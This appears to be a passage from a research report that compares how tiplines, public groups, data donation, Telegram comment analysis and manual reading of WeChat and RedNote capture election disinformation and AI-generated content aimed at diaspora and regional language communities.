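Voting took place in Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and Puducherry, where the main languages are Assamese, Malayalam, Tamil and Bengali. None of these languages reached the 100 checked tips that Shahi and Hale required for inclusion. Anyone using the tiplines to monitor those elections would have had little material in the languages of most voters. The number of tips in a language seems to depend more on who runs a tipline and where they advertise it than on where the election is.

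More tiplines would probably help. No user in the sample had claims checked by more than one organisation, which suggests that each tipline has different users and that a new one would reach new people. But tiplines, like user reports to WhatsApp, miss rumours that everyone in a group believes.

### Groups that anyone can join

Joining a public group takes only a link, so researchers can collect far more by joining groups than by waiting for tips. Garimella and Eckles had journalists label samples of images from the groups they joined, some chosen at random and some because they were popular. In an early version of the paper, they estimated that about 13 per cent of shared images were known misinformation, which they lowered to about 10 per cent in the published version. They also trained software to predict whether a viral image was misinformation, but it stopped working when the topics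 changed. This is a serious weakness during a campaign, when rumours change every week.

People who publish a group's link want strangers to join. Indian parties have created thousands of such groups to promote themselves, and a 2018 survey found that more than one in six Indian WhatsApp users belonged to at least one. A sample of public groups therefore contains a lot of organised politics and few conversations among relatives or neighbours. It can show what parties distribute openly, but someone hiding a campaign would have little reason to start it in a public group.

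The meaning of "viral" also varies between studies. The 2019 comparison defined popular items as those with more than 100 shares in the monitored groups. *Investigating Misinformation Dissemination on Social Media in Pakistan* (2021) counted a message as viral if it appeared in three or more groups. Of about 26,000 messages, 3.5 per cent met that threshold, and more than half of the viral texts were poems and inspirational quotations. Whether a message meets either threshold depends on how many groups the researchers monitor. A rumour that appears in three of 5,000 groups might not appear in a sample of 50.

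The donation studies use WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" label, which avoids this problem because it is based on the number of forwards in a chain, wherever they happen.

### Groups that users donate

In data donation, a member of a private group agrees to give researchers a copy of its messages. Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues (2025) used this method in India, Indonesia and Colombia for *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*. Their purpose-built tool skipped groups with fewer than six members, removed names, phone numbers and email addresses, and blurred faces. It then selected messages labelled "forwarded many times". A person who knew the local culture categorised each one, using the ten messages before and after it for context.

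| | Donors | Groups | Viral messages | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village in Jharkhand, India, 2023 | 31 | 164 | 604 | 26% |
| Indonesian students, 2024 | 74 | 97 | 177 | 30.5% |
| Colombia, 2024 | 75 | 140 | 610 | 10.5% |

Only the donors consented, not the other members of their groups, and the filters are meant partly to protect those members. Data donation is still very different from the operation in which someone working in Chinese extracted messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups to profile Uyghurs.

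The results depend heavily on who agrees to donate data. All 31 Indian donors were Hindu men aged 21 to 34, although Muslims make up a significant part of the village. Anti-Muslim content made up 44 per cent of the misinformation the donors had received. The study therefore has good evidence of what some Hindus in the village were sent about Muslims, but it has no data on what the village's Muslims were sent. An operator trying to frighten or divide that minority would work in groups the study did not cover.

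Caste and Hindu nationalist groups made up 13 per cent of the Indian groups but produced 40 per cent of the viral messages. A few more donors from one side or the other could therefore have changed the misinformation rate considerably.

Two findings look like leads for investigating influence operations. In Indonesia, nearly 7 per cent of the viral messages were political or entertainment content about China. None of it criticised China, and much of it compared the country favourably with others, most often the United States. In Colombia, a false warning about escaped convicts who abduct children appeared in distant groups on the same day, sometimes in altered form. The warning has circulated in Latin America since 2016. Garimella and colleagues suggest that individuals or unknown actors may be amplifying messages like this one.

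Either pattern could have an innocent explanation. Indonesian students may enjoy videos of Chinese cities, and parents in many countries forward warnings about kidnappers. To find out, an investigator would want to know which accounts introduced the messages and whether those accounts were connected, but the tool had, for good reason, removed the phone numbers.

The replies offer some evidence of how members received false messages. Other members corrected almost none of the 275 false messages in the three countries, although professional fact-checkers had already debunked 97 of them. The lack of corrections is hard to interpret, because people may have believed the message, ignored it, or thought it rude to contradict a relative.

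### AI-made content in the village sample

The earliest measurement of AI content in private WhatsApp groups comes from a larger data donation in rural India. Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse* describes about 400 people who gave access to more than 1,000 groups containing over a million items. About 2,000 of these items, from August to October 2023, carried the "forwarded many times" label. Annotators examined each by hand and identified fewer than a dozen (under 0.6 per cent) as AI-made, all of them images or videos.

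Some of the dozen were deceptive, such as pictures of a futuristic railway station supposedly in Ayodhya. Others were propaganda, including a video of a muscular Hindu monk lip-syncing to a speech against Muslims. One meme mocked Gandhi's non-violence by showing him rushing spinning wheels to Gaza. One was an erotic video, and some were merely inspirational.

This result is three years old. Garimella gives two reasons for finding no AI-written text. AI models still wrote poor Hindi in 2023, and people may not be able to recognise AI-written text. Models have since become fluent in Hindi, so only the second reason still applies, and it now applies to many images too. Someone who repeated the exercise by eye today would probably miss far more AI-generated content.

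If annotators are bad at spotting AI-written texts, finding none is weak evidence that there were none. If 25 of the viral texts had been AI-written and an annotator had a one-in-twenty chance of spotting each, the annotator would have missed all of them 28 per cent of the time.

The other gap comes from looking only at viral messages. Garimella argues that anything widely shared would probably have reached some of the 400 donors. That is reasonable for a video seen across India, but less so for a message that circulated only in Telugu or within one caste. The argument also doesn't cover messages that were rarely forwarded. The 2,000 viral items were about 0.2 per cent of everything in the donated groups, and nobody measured how much of the rest was AI-made.

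AI is particularly useful for messages that don't need to go viral, because it can write a different one for each group almost for free. If the invented consultancy split its 300 Telugu messages across 60 full groups, it could send five to each group and reach some 60,000 people without any message getting the label. Garimella also expects AI's real political value to come from personalised and targeted messages.

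Organised influence can be extensive even when little of the content is AI-generated. India's governing party, the BJP, had spent more than a decade building a network of people who write and distribute WhatsApp content, and Garimella thinks this network meant it had little need for AI in 2023. His estimate of the AI share had barely changed by the 2024 general election, when he told Context that "maybe 1%" of the content his team had seen was AI-generated (*'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*, 2024).

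In posts about an election on X around the same time, *Synthetic Politics* (2025) estimated that AI had made about 12 per cent of the images but only about 1 per cent of the texts. A tenth of the people who shared AI images accounted for 80 per cent of them. The gap between 12 per cent on X and under 1 per cent in Indian villages could reflect the country, the year, the platform or the method of identifying AI images, so it does not show that WhatsApp users see fewer of them.

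### India's deepfake helpline

The Misinformation Combat Alliance, an Indian fact-checking coalition, opened a WhatsApp tipline for suspected AI content in March 2024, just before a general election with about 969 million eligible voters. Its Deepfakes Analysis Unit accepted audio and video but not images. Raina (2024), who headed the unit, reported in *Year of elections* that it had reviewed hundreds of different files, most of them videos.

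Staff first looked at each file themselves. If they suspected AI, they ran several detection tools, and if at least three tools agreed, they sent the file to outside forensic experts. The unit then published a report and sent it to the person who had submitted the file. The unit defined a deepfake as AI-generated content that may mislead and a cheapfake as content made with basic editing software.

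Most submissions were not deepfakes. Raina told Context that simple methods accounted for most of the manipulation, though some files had an AI element. Neither account gives a percentage. Raina said the most common AI element was a synthetic voice laid over real or crudely edited footage, sometimes with the speaker's lips altered to match. Some files were closer to jokes, such as politicians delivering lines from Bollywood films.

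People sent these files because they already suspected AI, so AI should be more common among them than in WhatsApp messages generally. Simple fakes still predominated, which is decent evidence that AI video was not flooding the election. It is weaker evidence about AI that nobody noticed, since people who hear a convincing voice clip have no reason to ask for help.

The rule of three would also have missed some AI-made files. If the unit used five tools, and each independently caught 60 per cent of AI-made files, at least three would agree on 68 per cent of them. If each tool caught only 40 per cent, at least three would agree on 32 per cent. Raina says that tools struggle with synthetic speech, especially under music or background noise, so the unit was probably weakest on the kind of fake it saw most. But the rule reduces false accusations. If each tool independently flagged one genuine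 file in ten by mistake, three or more would agree on fewer than one in a hundred.

Audio that people forwarded to the helpline from encrypted chats could also lead investigators to the AI company account used to make it. The unit reported several cases to ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic voices, and ElevenLabs banned users who had made misleading audio with its tools.

### Counts from fact-checkers since 2024

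Fact-checkers have since reported a steep rise in AI-made items. In *BOOM Annual Report 2025*, Chowdhury (2026) counted 219 among the 1,067 items that the Indian fact-checking site BOOM debunked in 2025. They made up 20.5 per cent of BOOM's debunks, up from 8.35 per cent (108 items) in 2024. The number of debunks fell by about a sixth, so the share of AI-made items rose somewhat more than their number.

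Much of this was not political. BOOM classified 78 of the 219 as "AI slop", images and videos mass-produced to get clicks, such as a picture of the footballer Lionel Messi at a Hindu festival. Another 45 were deepfakes of prominent Indians, which BOOM considers part of a coordinated campaign. Many appeared after India's military action against Pakistan in May 2025. In 22 of them, the targets were military leaders, some of whom seemed to make damaging admissions about the conflict.

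In Brazil, the fact-checking organisation Lupa reported a 308 per cent increase in AI-made false content from 2024 to 2025, which would be a fourfold rise, according to Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026). Agência Brasil (2026) also reported on a study of falsehoods in different languages, in which fact-checks of AI-made content rose from 160 in 2023 to 578 in 2025, and there were already 205 by March 2026.

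These figures are shares or counts of what fact-checkers chose to examine from every platform they follow. They leave out genuine messages, so they can't be compared directly with the village figure of under 0.6 per cent. As a rough conversion, if a fifth of the misinformation in the Jharkhand village were AI-made, as in BOOM's debunks, AI-made misinformation would be about 5 per cent of the village's viral messages. This suggests that the 2023 figure could now be too low by a factor of about nine, though it assumes that a village's rumours resemble a national newsroom's caseload, which is doubtful.

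On public platforms, researchers can better estimate what people see. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) draws on about 3.3 million posts collected from six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain in October 2025. Researchers sampled 500 posts per platform in each country, giving popular posts a higher chance of selection so that the results would approximate what people saw. Professional fact-checkers then assessed the posts, including for AI-made misinformation. The method requires view counts, which WhatsApp's private chats don't have, and none of the six platforms was a messaging app.

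### How each collection would treat the Telugu campaign

The consultancy's 300 messages about election-rigging would reach a tipline only if some readers doubted them and knew where to send them. If an AI model had worded all 300 differently, software might then treat each tip as a separate rumour, and the Checkpoint journalist read only clusters of at least five similar messages. The 213 versions of the false advice about challenge votes did cluster, but they probably descended from a common text, and the consultancy's messages might not have.

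Researchers in public groups would not see the messages while they stayed in neighbourhood groups, but might see the rumour later if somebody shared it in a public group. In 2019, 93 per cent of the checkable claims in the tipline's larger text clusters also appeared in public groups, so popular rumours do reach them. But by then the text would come from an ordinary voter rather than one of the consultancy's 60 phones.

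Donation has the best chance of collecting the original messages. If 30 million people in the region used WhatsApp and the campaign's 60 groups had 60,000 members between them, 400 randomly chosen donors would have a 55 per cent chance of including at least one member. With 31 donors, as in Jharkhand, the chance would be 6 per cent. Real donors are not a random sample, and some would decline to share a campaign group. Even if a donor did share one, the tool would discard the messages, because nobody had forwarded them five times.

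Researchers could keep more than the viral messages, though this would reduce users' privacy. They could also replace each phone number with a scrambled code, which would let them recognise the same sender in several groups without identifying that person. With enough donors, 60 senders who kept raising the same subject would stand out. But anyone who obtained the data and the key could trace what particular people had said, which in some countries would put those people in danger.

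### Automated comments on Telegram

On Telegram's public channels, researchers can see which account posted each comment, so they can look for networks of accounts. *Digital occupation* (2025) did this for channels that serve Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine, where residents have little access to Ukrainian media and many depend on Telegram for news. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) produced the study with OpenMinds, a company that works for governments including Ukraine's.

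The researchers chose 110 news-style channels with clear links to an occupied place and open comment sections. They downloaded 2.9 million comments from January 2024 to April 2025, then looked for accounts that posted unusually often or repeated identical comments, especially ones that other accounts also posted. They identified 3,634 accounts, which had written 96,684 of the comments, about 3.3 per cent. They then followed these accounts into more channels and found 316,790 comments from them in channels for the occupied territories.

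Other features supported the identification. Usernames were often random strings of Latin letters, profile photos were rare, and one account changed from "Maria Gorbunova" to a male persona while keeping its username. The comments were longer than those of ordinary users. Posting times did not help because the accounts kept normal daytime hours, though one account wrote 1,391 comments in one day, an average of one every 36 seconds. Telegram appears to have removed many of the busiest accounts, but new ones quickly replaced them. In September 2024, 124 accounts stopped commenting on the same day and 159 new ones started within three days.

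Praise for Russia made up nearly twice the share of the accounts' comments in the occupied territories as it did elsewhere. The comments in the territories promised repairs to the water supply, thanked local officials and described residents as grateful to Putin. DFRLab thinks the aim was to make support for the occupation look like the majority view, whether or not anybody was persuaded. The study did not measure persuasion, and residents would be at risk if they talked to outsiders about it.

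The evidence that AI was used is indirect. About a third of the comments were unique, and some were grammatical but absurd or accidentally anti-Russian, as if a machine had rephrased a sentence and nobody had checked the result. DFRLab concluded that operators were probably using language models to produce comments by rewriting a smaller set of messages. That is plausible, but DFRLab did not estimate how many comments a model had written.

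The researchers labelled 3,450 comments by hand and trained a classifier that recognised pro-Russian messages with an F1 score of 0.96. They had no list of confirmed bots against which to test their identification of automated accounts, so it is unknown how many of the 3,634 accounts were run by enthusiastic people rather than bots. Two-thirds of the comments were repeats, which is unsurprising because repetition was one of the reasons for selecting the accounts. The method would probably have missed an account that posted 20 differently worded comments a day.

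Operators are moving away from copied text. According to the Ukrainian site dev.ua, 95 per cent of bot comments in Telegram channels during Moldova's 2025 election were unique, so searching for copied text would have caught very few of them. Investigators can still use account names, sudden account replacements and the spread of one account across dozens of channels, none of which depend on the language of the comments. DFRLab's *How inauthentic accounts exploit Telegram comments to spread anti-Ukrainian narratives* (2024), an analysis of more than 580,000 comments, found coordinated accounts writing in both Russian and Ukrainian.

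Estimates of the share of Telegram comments written by bots vary widely. *The war on Telegram* (Komersant Ukrainian, 2025) reports that Andriy Kovalenko, who heads the Ukrainian government's Center for Countering Disinformation, said in December 2025 that Russian bot farms wrote more than 67 per cent of comments in the Ukrainian part of Telegram. That is about 20 times the 3.3 per cent found in the 110 channels. The two figures cover different channels and dates, and 3.3 per cent is probably too low, because the method misses careful accounts. But other researchers can repeat the count of 3,634 accounts and dispute its criteria. Kovalenko's figure is an official's wartime estimate and should carry much less weight until someone can check how he reached it.

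## What fieldwork on WeChat and RedNote shows

Researchers can download millions of comments from Telegram's public channels. WeChat also has public posts, but it prohibits outside automated tools, as does RedNote (also called Xiaohongshu), a Chinese app similar to Instagram. To learn what Chinese speakers abroad see on these apps, researchers have to open them and read. A team led by Fan Yang of the University of Melbourne has done this during several Australian votes, producing the fullest record of political content on WeChat outside China.

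### How a story reaches a reader

Most news on WeChat comes from Official Accounts, the branded feeds that media companies, businesses and public bodies run inside the app. Yang, Fordyce and Heemsbergen (2024), in *Toward a Translational News Ecology*, describe how Australian accounts work. An editor at a small Chinese-language company picks a story from the English-language press, rewrites it in Chinese and adds it to a bulletin of up to eight articles a day. WeChat's automated censorship checks the bulletin before subscribers receive it. Each account must be linked to a business registered in China, and whoever registers the account needs a Chinese identity card. Australian politicians therefore had Chinese nationals register accounts for them.

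Tencent no longer sells targeted advertising in Australia, so the accounts sell their own space, and their income depends on clicks. This gives editors a reason to make a dull visa announcement sound alarming. WeChat officially bans political advertising, but parties buy space from the accounts.

Subscribers then pass articles to friends, either through Moments, a feed that only a user's contacts can see, or in private groups. Columbia Journalism Review's *WeChatting American Politics* (2018), a study from Columbia University's Tow Center, surveyed 407 users in the United States in August 2017. In the previous week, 87 per cent had read an article that a friend posted and 79 per cent had read one from a chat group, but 57 per cent had browsed an account they subscribed to. The respondents came from Chinese organisations, school mailing lists and personal contacts, so they don't represent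 all users. Still, an outsider who reads every Official Account would see what editors publish but miss the private sharing through which most of these people found it.

Tencent moderates under Chinese law, and its priorities differ from those of an Australian or Canadian election regulator. WeChat bars non-state accounts from discussing China's leaders but usually lets through articles about foreign politicians. Moderators generally look at a misleading story about Australian taxes only if users report it. *The 2019 Australian federal election on WeChat Official Accounts*, a study by Yang and Fran Martin in Melbourne Asia Review, describes accounts that posted false stories for clicks and deleted them before anyone could complain. Screenshots of one deleted article kept circulating in private groups.

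### Reading 135 accounts by hand

Yang's team calls its method "share-capture". The researchers searched for accounts that mentioned Australia or its main cities, followed WeChat's suggestions to find more, and subscribed to 135. Each morning, a researcher who reads Chinese chose relevant articles by their headlines, read them in full and labelled their themes. In the later studies, the researcher shared each article to a Telegram group, where a bot saved it. Short videos have no web address of their own, so someone had to save each one separately.

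A human reader can notice when a true quotation appears under a misleading headline, which keyword software would probably miss. But the method covers only public posts from accounts the team knows about, and it misses stories deleted before the morning check. By January 2023, only 99 of the 135 accounts were still active. Comments also don't reliably show readers' views, because an Official Account's managers decide which ones to display.

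### Three Australian votes

For the 2022 federal election, the team collected 3,462 articles published from May 2021 to May 2022. Commercial outlets run by Chinese Australians made up 56 per cent of the accounts that covered the election, China-based media 29 per cent and businesses such as migration agencies 14 per cent. Only two accounts belonged to politicians. All but 28 of the articles contained material translated from other Australian media, so they covered similar issues to English-language news, with more coverage of immigration and relations with China. The team found 133 articles with advertisements for particular candidates.

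Yang and colleagues saw no coordinated effort by Chinese state bodies to favour a party, and the Chinese embassy's account did not cover the election. They also noted that none of the China-based accounts identified itself as state media, but this is weak evidence against state involvement, since a covert account would not identify itself either.

*Contextualizing critical disinformation during the 2023 Voice referendum on WeChat* (Yang, Heemsbergen and Fordyce, 2025) examined the October 2023 referendum in which voters rejected the Voice, a proposed body through which Indigenous Australians would advise Parliament. The researchers collected 262 articles, 20 short videos and 2,715 comments, sorted them by position and theme, and recorded views, likes and shares. Only 52 articles openly supported a No vote, and most took no side but used a sensational tone.

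The videos were much more one-sided. Those supporting No averaged 4,447 shares, about 12 times as many as those supporting Yes, and nearly 92 per cent of the comments on the videos favoured No. Yet Chinese Australian voters leaned towards Yes, according to research that Yang and colleagues cite. Supporters of No may have been more active online, or somebody may have inflated the numbers. The team thought that some of the amplification might not be organic, because the engagement was unusual for WeChat media accounts. They would have needed Tencent's records of who shared the videos to find out.

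One video by a man who ran a lifestyle account called YamiChew got over 10,000 reposts in its first day. He calmly explained why he was voting No and wore a badge that said so. He claimed that the Voice would be a fourth constitutional power, although it could only have given advice. The Australian broadcaster SBS reported that he was a Liberal Party member and referendum volunteer. This case doesn't fit the definition of an influence operation well, because he spoke openly as himself, even if many viewers didn't know about his party ties.

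The study defines disinformation broadly to include mixtures of truth and falsehood that reinforce racial hierarchies. This lets the researchers examine racist half-truths that a fact-checker would not flag, but critics could object that the definition treats some sincere opinions as disinformation.

For the 2025 federal election, the team, by then called RECapture, narrowed its test to deliberate misrepresentation of policies, or manipulation of political speech, to influence voters. It also added RedNote, where political information spreads much more easily than on WeChat, according to Yang in ABC's *Chinese social media platform RedNote fuels misinformation concerns in Australian election*. In *Disinformation as a Vibe in Content Directed at Chinese-Australian Audiences*, notes from a conference talk by two of the researchers, Bruns (2025) reports that the team identified some 280 disinformation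 posts and 941 disinformation advertisements among about 5,000 election items.

The team described two examples in The Conversation's *This election, disinformation is swirling on Chinese social media* (2025), which Information Age republished. A RedNote post took a speech in which the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called immigration "balanced" and presented it as a promise of amnesty for all. On WeChat, the outlet AFN Daily ran an article headlined (in translation) "I am furious! How shameless!" It quoted a poll selectively and claimed that Labor had naturalised 12,500 people, mostly Indians, to sway votes. A minister had already denied this claim. Readers had to scroll past four advertisements, one for a Liberal candidate. The article had 28,400 clicks within a day.

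RECapture concluded that commercial and domestic political interests were driving disinformation in this election. The evidence for commercial interests is good, since the outlets earn money from attention and the articles seem written to get it. The role of political interests is harder to judge. The team said it was still working out who was behind the cases but knew it was not political parties, and it did not explain how it had ruled them out. Parties did pay for advertising on WeChat. Asia Times reports that the team counted 319 advertisements for the Liberals, 68 for Labor and 258 for independents from October 2024 to April 2025.

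Those 645 advertisements are fewer than the 941 that the team classed as disinformation, so the larger figure must include other advertisers, dates or platforms. Outsiders could not easily check this during the campaign because, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Misinformation in politics*, the RECapture report on which the ABC relied had not been released publicly.

### Canada in 2021, 2023 and 2025

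Canadian investigators found signs of state involvement on WeChat. Before the September 2021 election, an essay on the app warned Chinese Canadians about Kenny Chiu, a Conservative MP who wanted a register of foreign agents. It claimed his proposed law would lead to the suppression and monitoring of their community, which Chiu strongly denied. A news outlet's account published the essay on 9 September, and the next day an account called "Toronto consulate" included it in its daily briefing.

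DFRLab's *China-linked WeChat accounts spread disinformation in advance of 2021 Canadian election* traced that account to HuayiNet, a private translation company that works closely with Chinese consulates, rather than to the consulate itself. DFRLab also noted that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, had attacked the Conservatives on the day the essay appeared, and that the outlet behind the essay had previously used state media's vocabulary about Hong Kong. It concluded that these similarities showed at least the potential for coordination. They are also consistent with a private company repeating what it expects its official clients to like.

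Chiu lost his seat after a swing of more than 15 points. He partly blamed the attacks, but a group of Chinese Canadian Conservatives blamed the party's stance on China. A poll before the vote had found that nearly two-thirds of Chinese voters supported other parties.

The later Canadian cases involve Youli-Youmian, an anonymous blog that Canadian officials describe as WeChat's most popular news account. Analysts at Canada's foreign ministry found in June 2023 that it had spread false narratives about Michael Chong, another Conservative MP. In January 2025 it targeted Chrystia Freeland, who was running for the Liberal leadership.

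During the 2025 election campaign, a task force of Canada's intelligence agencies, police and foreign ministry reported a third operation, about the prime minister, Mark Carney. SITE Task Force's *Information operation on WeChat targeting the 45th General Election* (2025) describes articles that first played up his tough position on the United States and then targeted his experience and credentials. Each article drew 85,000 to 130,000 interactions, compared with an average of about 30,000 for a post by the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. After the articles of 25 March, 30 smaller accounts reposted them over four days, often within minutes of one another. The task force also cited intelligence linking Youli-Youmian to the party's Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, which oversees the police and courts.

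The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, at McGill University in Montreal, then examined the blog's posts from March and April. Four of the 93 posts in March were mainly about Canada, while 58 per cent were about the United States. The articles about Canada seemed factual and did not clearly favour a candidate. The most popular of them ranked 22nd in engagement among the month's posts. The centre found "no cause for alarm", though it accepted the intelligence link and wanted the blog added to lists of state-linked media.

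The two teams chose different baselines. A comparison with the *People's Daily* shows that Youli-Youmian is popular. The centre's comparison with the blog's other posts is better for judging whether Canada received special treatment, but it may not detect inflated engagement. The task force cites a report that managers of Chinese state enterprises often assign employees to share the blog's articles. If they do this for most articles, the blog's ordinary engagement is already inflated, and an inflated article about Carney would look normal.

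The task force's estimate of one to three million views also doesn't show how many came from Canada, a number only Tencent could provide. The task force says WeChat has 1.3 billion users worldwide and a little over a million in Canada. If Canadian users were as likely as other users to read the articles, about 2,300 of three million views would have come from Canada. If they were 20 times as likely, the figure would be about 45,000.

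The centre found a smaller campaign in the other direction on RedNote. Several new accounts, all with fewer than 300 followers, posted only pro-Conservative material, much of it copied from X and TikTok with Chinese subtitles. They left near-identical comments and mostly went quiet after the election. Few people responded to the posts, and the centre did not establish who ran the accounts.

### Who was behind it

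The Australian and Canadian findings appear to conflict, but most of the difference comes from the evidence that each team had.

| Investigation | Main evidence | What it can attribute | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2022 | Public articles and advertisements | Publishers' business model, paid party advertising | Who controls anonymous accounts |
| Yang and colleagues, 2023 | Articles, videos, comments, engagement | One video to a party member | Whether anyone inflated engagement |
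| RECapture, 2025 | Public posts and advertisements on two apps | Likely commercial motives | Names of those responsible |
| DFRLab, 2021 | Public articles, business ties, similar wording | One account to a company close to consulates | Whether officials gave orders |
| SITE Task Force, 2025 | Posting patterns and secret intelligence | The blog to a Communist Party body | How strong the intelligence is, how many Canadians read the posts |
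| Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2025 | All of one blog's posts over two months | Nothing about ownership | Whether the blog's usual engagement is genuine |

Yang's team read a broad selection of local outlets and could describe what was typical, while the Canadian task force investigated one blog with help from intelligence agencies and could say who was probably behind it. Both findings could be right, even about the same country. A local outlet may exaggerate a visa rule for advertising money on the same day that a party body in Beijing promotes an article about the prime minister. If Australian outlets carried a state-backed story to attract clicks, Yang's method would correctly record a commercial publisher but miss the state backing.

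The disagreement is about whether the Carney articles were an operation aimed at Chinese Canadians. The public evidence that they were is weak. The strongest evidence is the reposting by 30 accounts, but copying is so common on WeChat that this needs careful interpretation.

The Tow Center study describes a 2017 rumour that left-wing activists were about to start a civil war in American cities. Thirty WeChat outlets published nearly the same article, with the same tweet and the same list of cities, and drew at least 472,625 views. Columbia Journalism Review found that 17 of them were local outlets, covering subjects such as housing or classified advertisements, that had copied a popular story to attract readers. A rule that treated near-identical articles as a sign of covert coordination would have flagged all 30.

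According to the SITE Task Force, the 30 accounts that reposted Youli-Youmian published nothing original and seemed to exist only to promote that blog. A classifieds outlet, by contrast, has a business of its own. Investigators could strengthen the case by checking whether the accounts carried advertising. If they earned nothing from promoting somebody else's blog, a commercial motive would be less likely.

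The Tow study, which covered 3,837 articles from 25 outlets, describes WeChat as it used to be. It found little algorithmic influence on the app, where Moments appeared in chronological order. WeChat now recommends short videos based on people's preferences, contacts and location. But the study's finding about corrections may well still hold. When one outlet debunked the civil-war story, the correction received about 11,000 views, roughly one for every 43 that the rumour received.

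### Why relatives' messages go unchecked

*I Don't Even Watch News (Voluntarily) on WeChat* (Mimizuka, Glover and colleagues, 2026) draws on 61 interviews with Chinese, Indian and Mexican Americans in Texas about messaging apps. Most participants did not go to the apps for news but came across it there anyway, along with falsehoods. They were often annoyed but felt unable to leave, because their families and communities organised their lives in the same groups. The researchers call this "socially-compelled" exposure.

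Katlyn Glover, one of the researchers, told NextShark that people were less likely to check information when it came from a trusted network. One of the Chinese American interviewees quoted in Cook (2026), *PRC Media Influence and U.S. Midterms*, said that her father had passed on news of a winner in Boston's mayoral race before the election took place, and that older relatives believe such stories because friends send them. The same closeness discourages corrections. A 19-year-old whom Cook also quotes felt it would be wrong to criticise elders, especially in a group chat.

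This means that an operator may need to convince only one member, because that person's relatives will treat the message as the member's own. Few people will argue with a false message, report it or send it to a tipline, which leaves monitors with little evidence. Censorship removes more. A 50-year-old interviewee said that she and her friends avoid politics on WeChat, even in the United States, because they cannot speak freely on the app.

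The interviews are much weaker evidence about how many people are deceived. One quoted participant described her father and mother-in-law as easily led, and another said the same of voters in general, but people commonly think others are easier to fool than themselves. A Sydney voter quoted in SBS's *Voters are being engaged on Chinese social media this election* said the opposite, that most Chinese people can tell what is real if they see enough. Nobody has tested either view by showing group members true and false messages from relatives and strangers.

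### How much of it is AI-made

No published study appears to have measured the share of AI-generated political content on WeChat or RedNote. RECapture counted disinformation regardless of whether a person or AI wrote it. The Canadian centre helped examine nearly 700 TikTok accounts that often posted about the 2025 election, and found that about 30 per cent were faceless or published mainly AI-generated material. It reported no equivalent figure for the Chinese apps. There are therefore no measurements to confirm or refute claims that AI has flooded Chinese-language groups abroad.

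The apps' own labels might provide a rough count of AI content, though RECapture warned in April 2025 that WeChat's and RedNote's systems for flagging it did not always work. Chinese rules have required platforms to label such content since September 2025, and a new count could show whether labelling has improved. It would still miss content from operators who remove the labels.

Operators sometimes reveal their use of AI by accident. *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) describes a post from a Chinese content farm that included part of a prompt for an article of at most 500 words, in Traditional Chinese, for readers in Taiwan. Somebody deleted the line within two minutes, but a team led by the political scientist Austin Wang found it in the post's editing history. This is strong evidence that one publisher used AI to target Taiwan, though one case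 doesn't show how often others do.

Yang's archive could support a better estimate. It begins in May 2021, well before ChatGPT's release, and held more than 21,000 articles by 2024. Researchers could look for words and phrases that suddenly became common after AI writing tools spread, and use them to estimate how much of the later text is machine-written without judging individual articles. But almost all the outlets translate English news, and many editors probably now use AI to do it, so a high figure might mostly reflect faster translation.

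### What a foreign owner can do

A government that distrusts Tencent has reason to worry about suppression, which leaves little evidence for outsiders to find. WeChat's censorship can stop an Official Account's article before anyone reads it. During the 2025 Canadian campaign, officials saw China-based platforms filtering the Chinese name of Joe Tay, a Conservative candidate wanted by Hong Kong police, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *PRC-linked repression campaign targets Canadian candidate Joe Tay*. A researcher who collected public posts might have concluded that Chinese Canadians had no interest in Tay. To detect filtering, monitors have to post or search for several candidates' names and compare the results.

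People also censor themselves to stay on the app. Australian politicians' accounts in 2022 left out their comments on Hong Kong, Taiwan and human rights in China. A voter who relied on those accounts would have seen a friendlier version of each party's China policy, even if Tencent deleted nothing.

Promotion is harder to detect. If Tencent made its recommendation system show one candidate's videos more often, outsiders would have trouble telling this from genuine popularity. The Australian and Canadian studies found no evidence that it has done this. Researchers could test for it with accounts that differ only in stated location or interests, but the apps might treat these accounts as fake and ban them.

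Host governments have limited means of finding out. Global News reported that Canada raised the Youli-Youmian accounts with Tencent and cited the company's own rules against disinformation, but any action was up to Tencent. Australian law requires election material to say who authorised it, but some of the referendum videos on WeChat did not. The Australian Electoral Commission told the ABC that it knew of political misinformation on RedNote but was not proactively monitoring the app. It said it would act on unauthorised content if somebody reported it. European-style rights for researchers to request data could help, if a company answerable to Beijing complied.

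Persuading people to leave WeChat would not necessarily make monitoring easier. Gladys Liu, then a Liberal MP, tried to move her Chinese-speaking supporters from WeChat to WhatsApp around the 2022 election and met a backlash. If they had moved, Yang's team would have lost the public accounts it could read, and WhatsApp's encryption would have hidden the conversations from both researchers and the company.

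### Chinese-language disinformation on X

A platform's ownership is also a poor predictor of where an influence operation will appear. On 29 October 2026, days before the US midterms, Cook wrote that public reporting had not identified visible Chinese activity aimed at the elections, and warned that almost nobody had looked at WeChat. The next day the analysis firm Graphika reported that accounts linked to Spamouflage, the long-running Chinese network, were posing as American voters on X, which an American company owns.

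Tang (2026), in *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*, quotes Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher who tracks Spamouflage. Linvill thinks the network has no chance of swaying American political debate. He considers it more effective at silencing people, because its accounts often attack members of the Chinese diaspora. A monitor who checked only Chinese-owned apps would miss those attacks.

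Material also moves between the two kinds of platform. The pro-Conservative accounts on RedNote took posts from X, and the civil-war rumour of 2017 reached WeChat with a tweet attached. In *From X to WeChat*, Hu (2025) reports on fact-checkers who follow false claims from X into Chinese-language spaces and feel outmatched. DFRLab's *Protecting point-to-point messaging apps* (2023) found more generally that conversations on messaging apps often link to social media and the open web.

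This gives monitors who read Chinese and watch X closely a chance to find some rumours before they enter private groups. Watching X would not help with a story that starts in a WeChat group, as the one about the wrong mayor may have. Nobody has measured what share of the political rumours in Chinese diaspora groups began on a public platform, so it is hard to say how much monitoring X could make up for the lack of access to WeChat.

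## How well platforms moderate languages other than English

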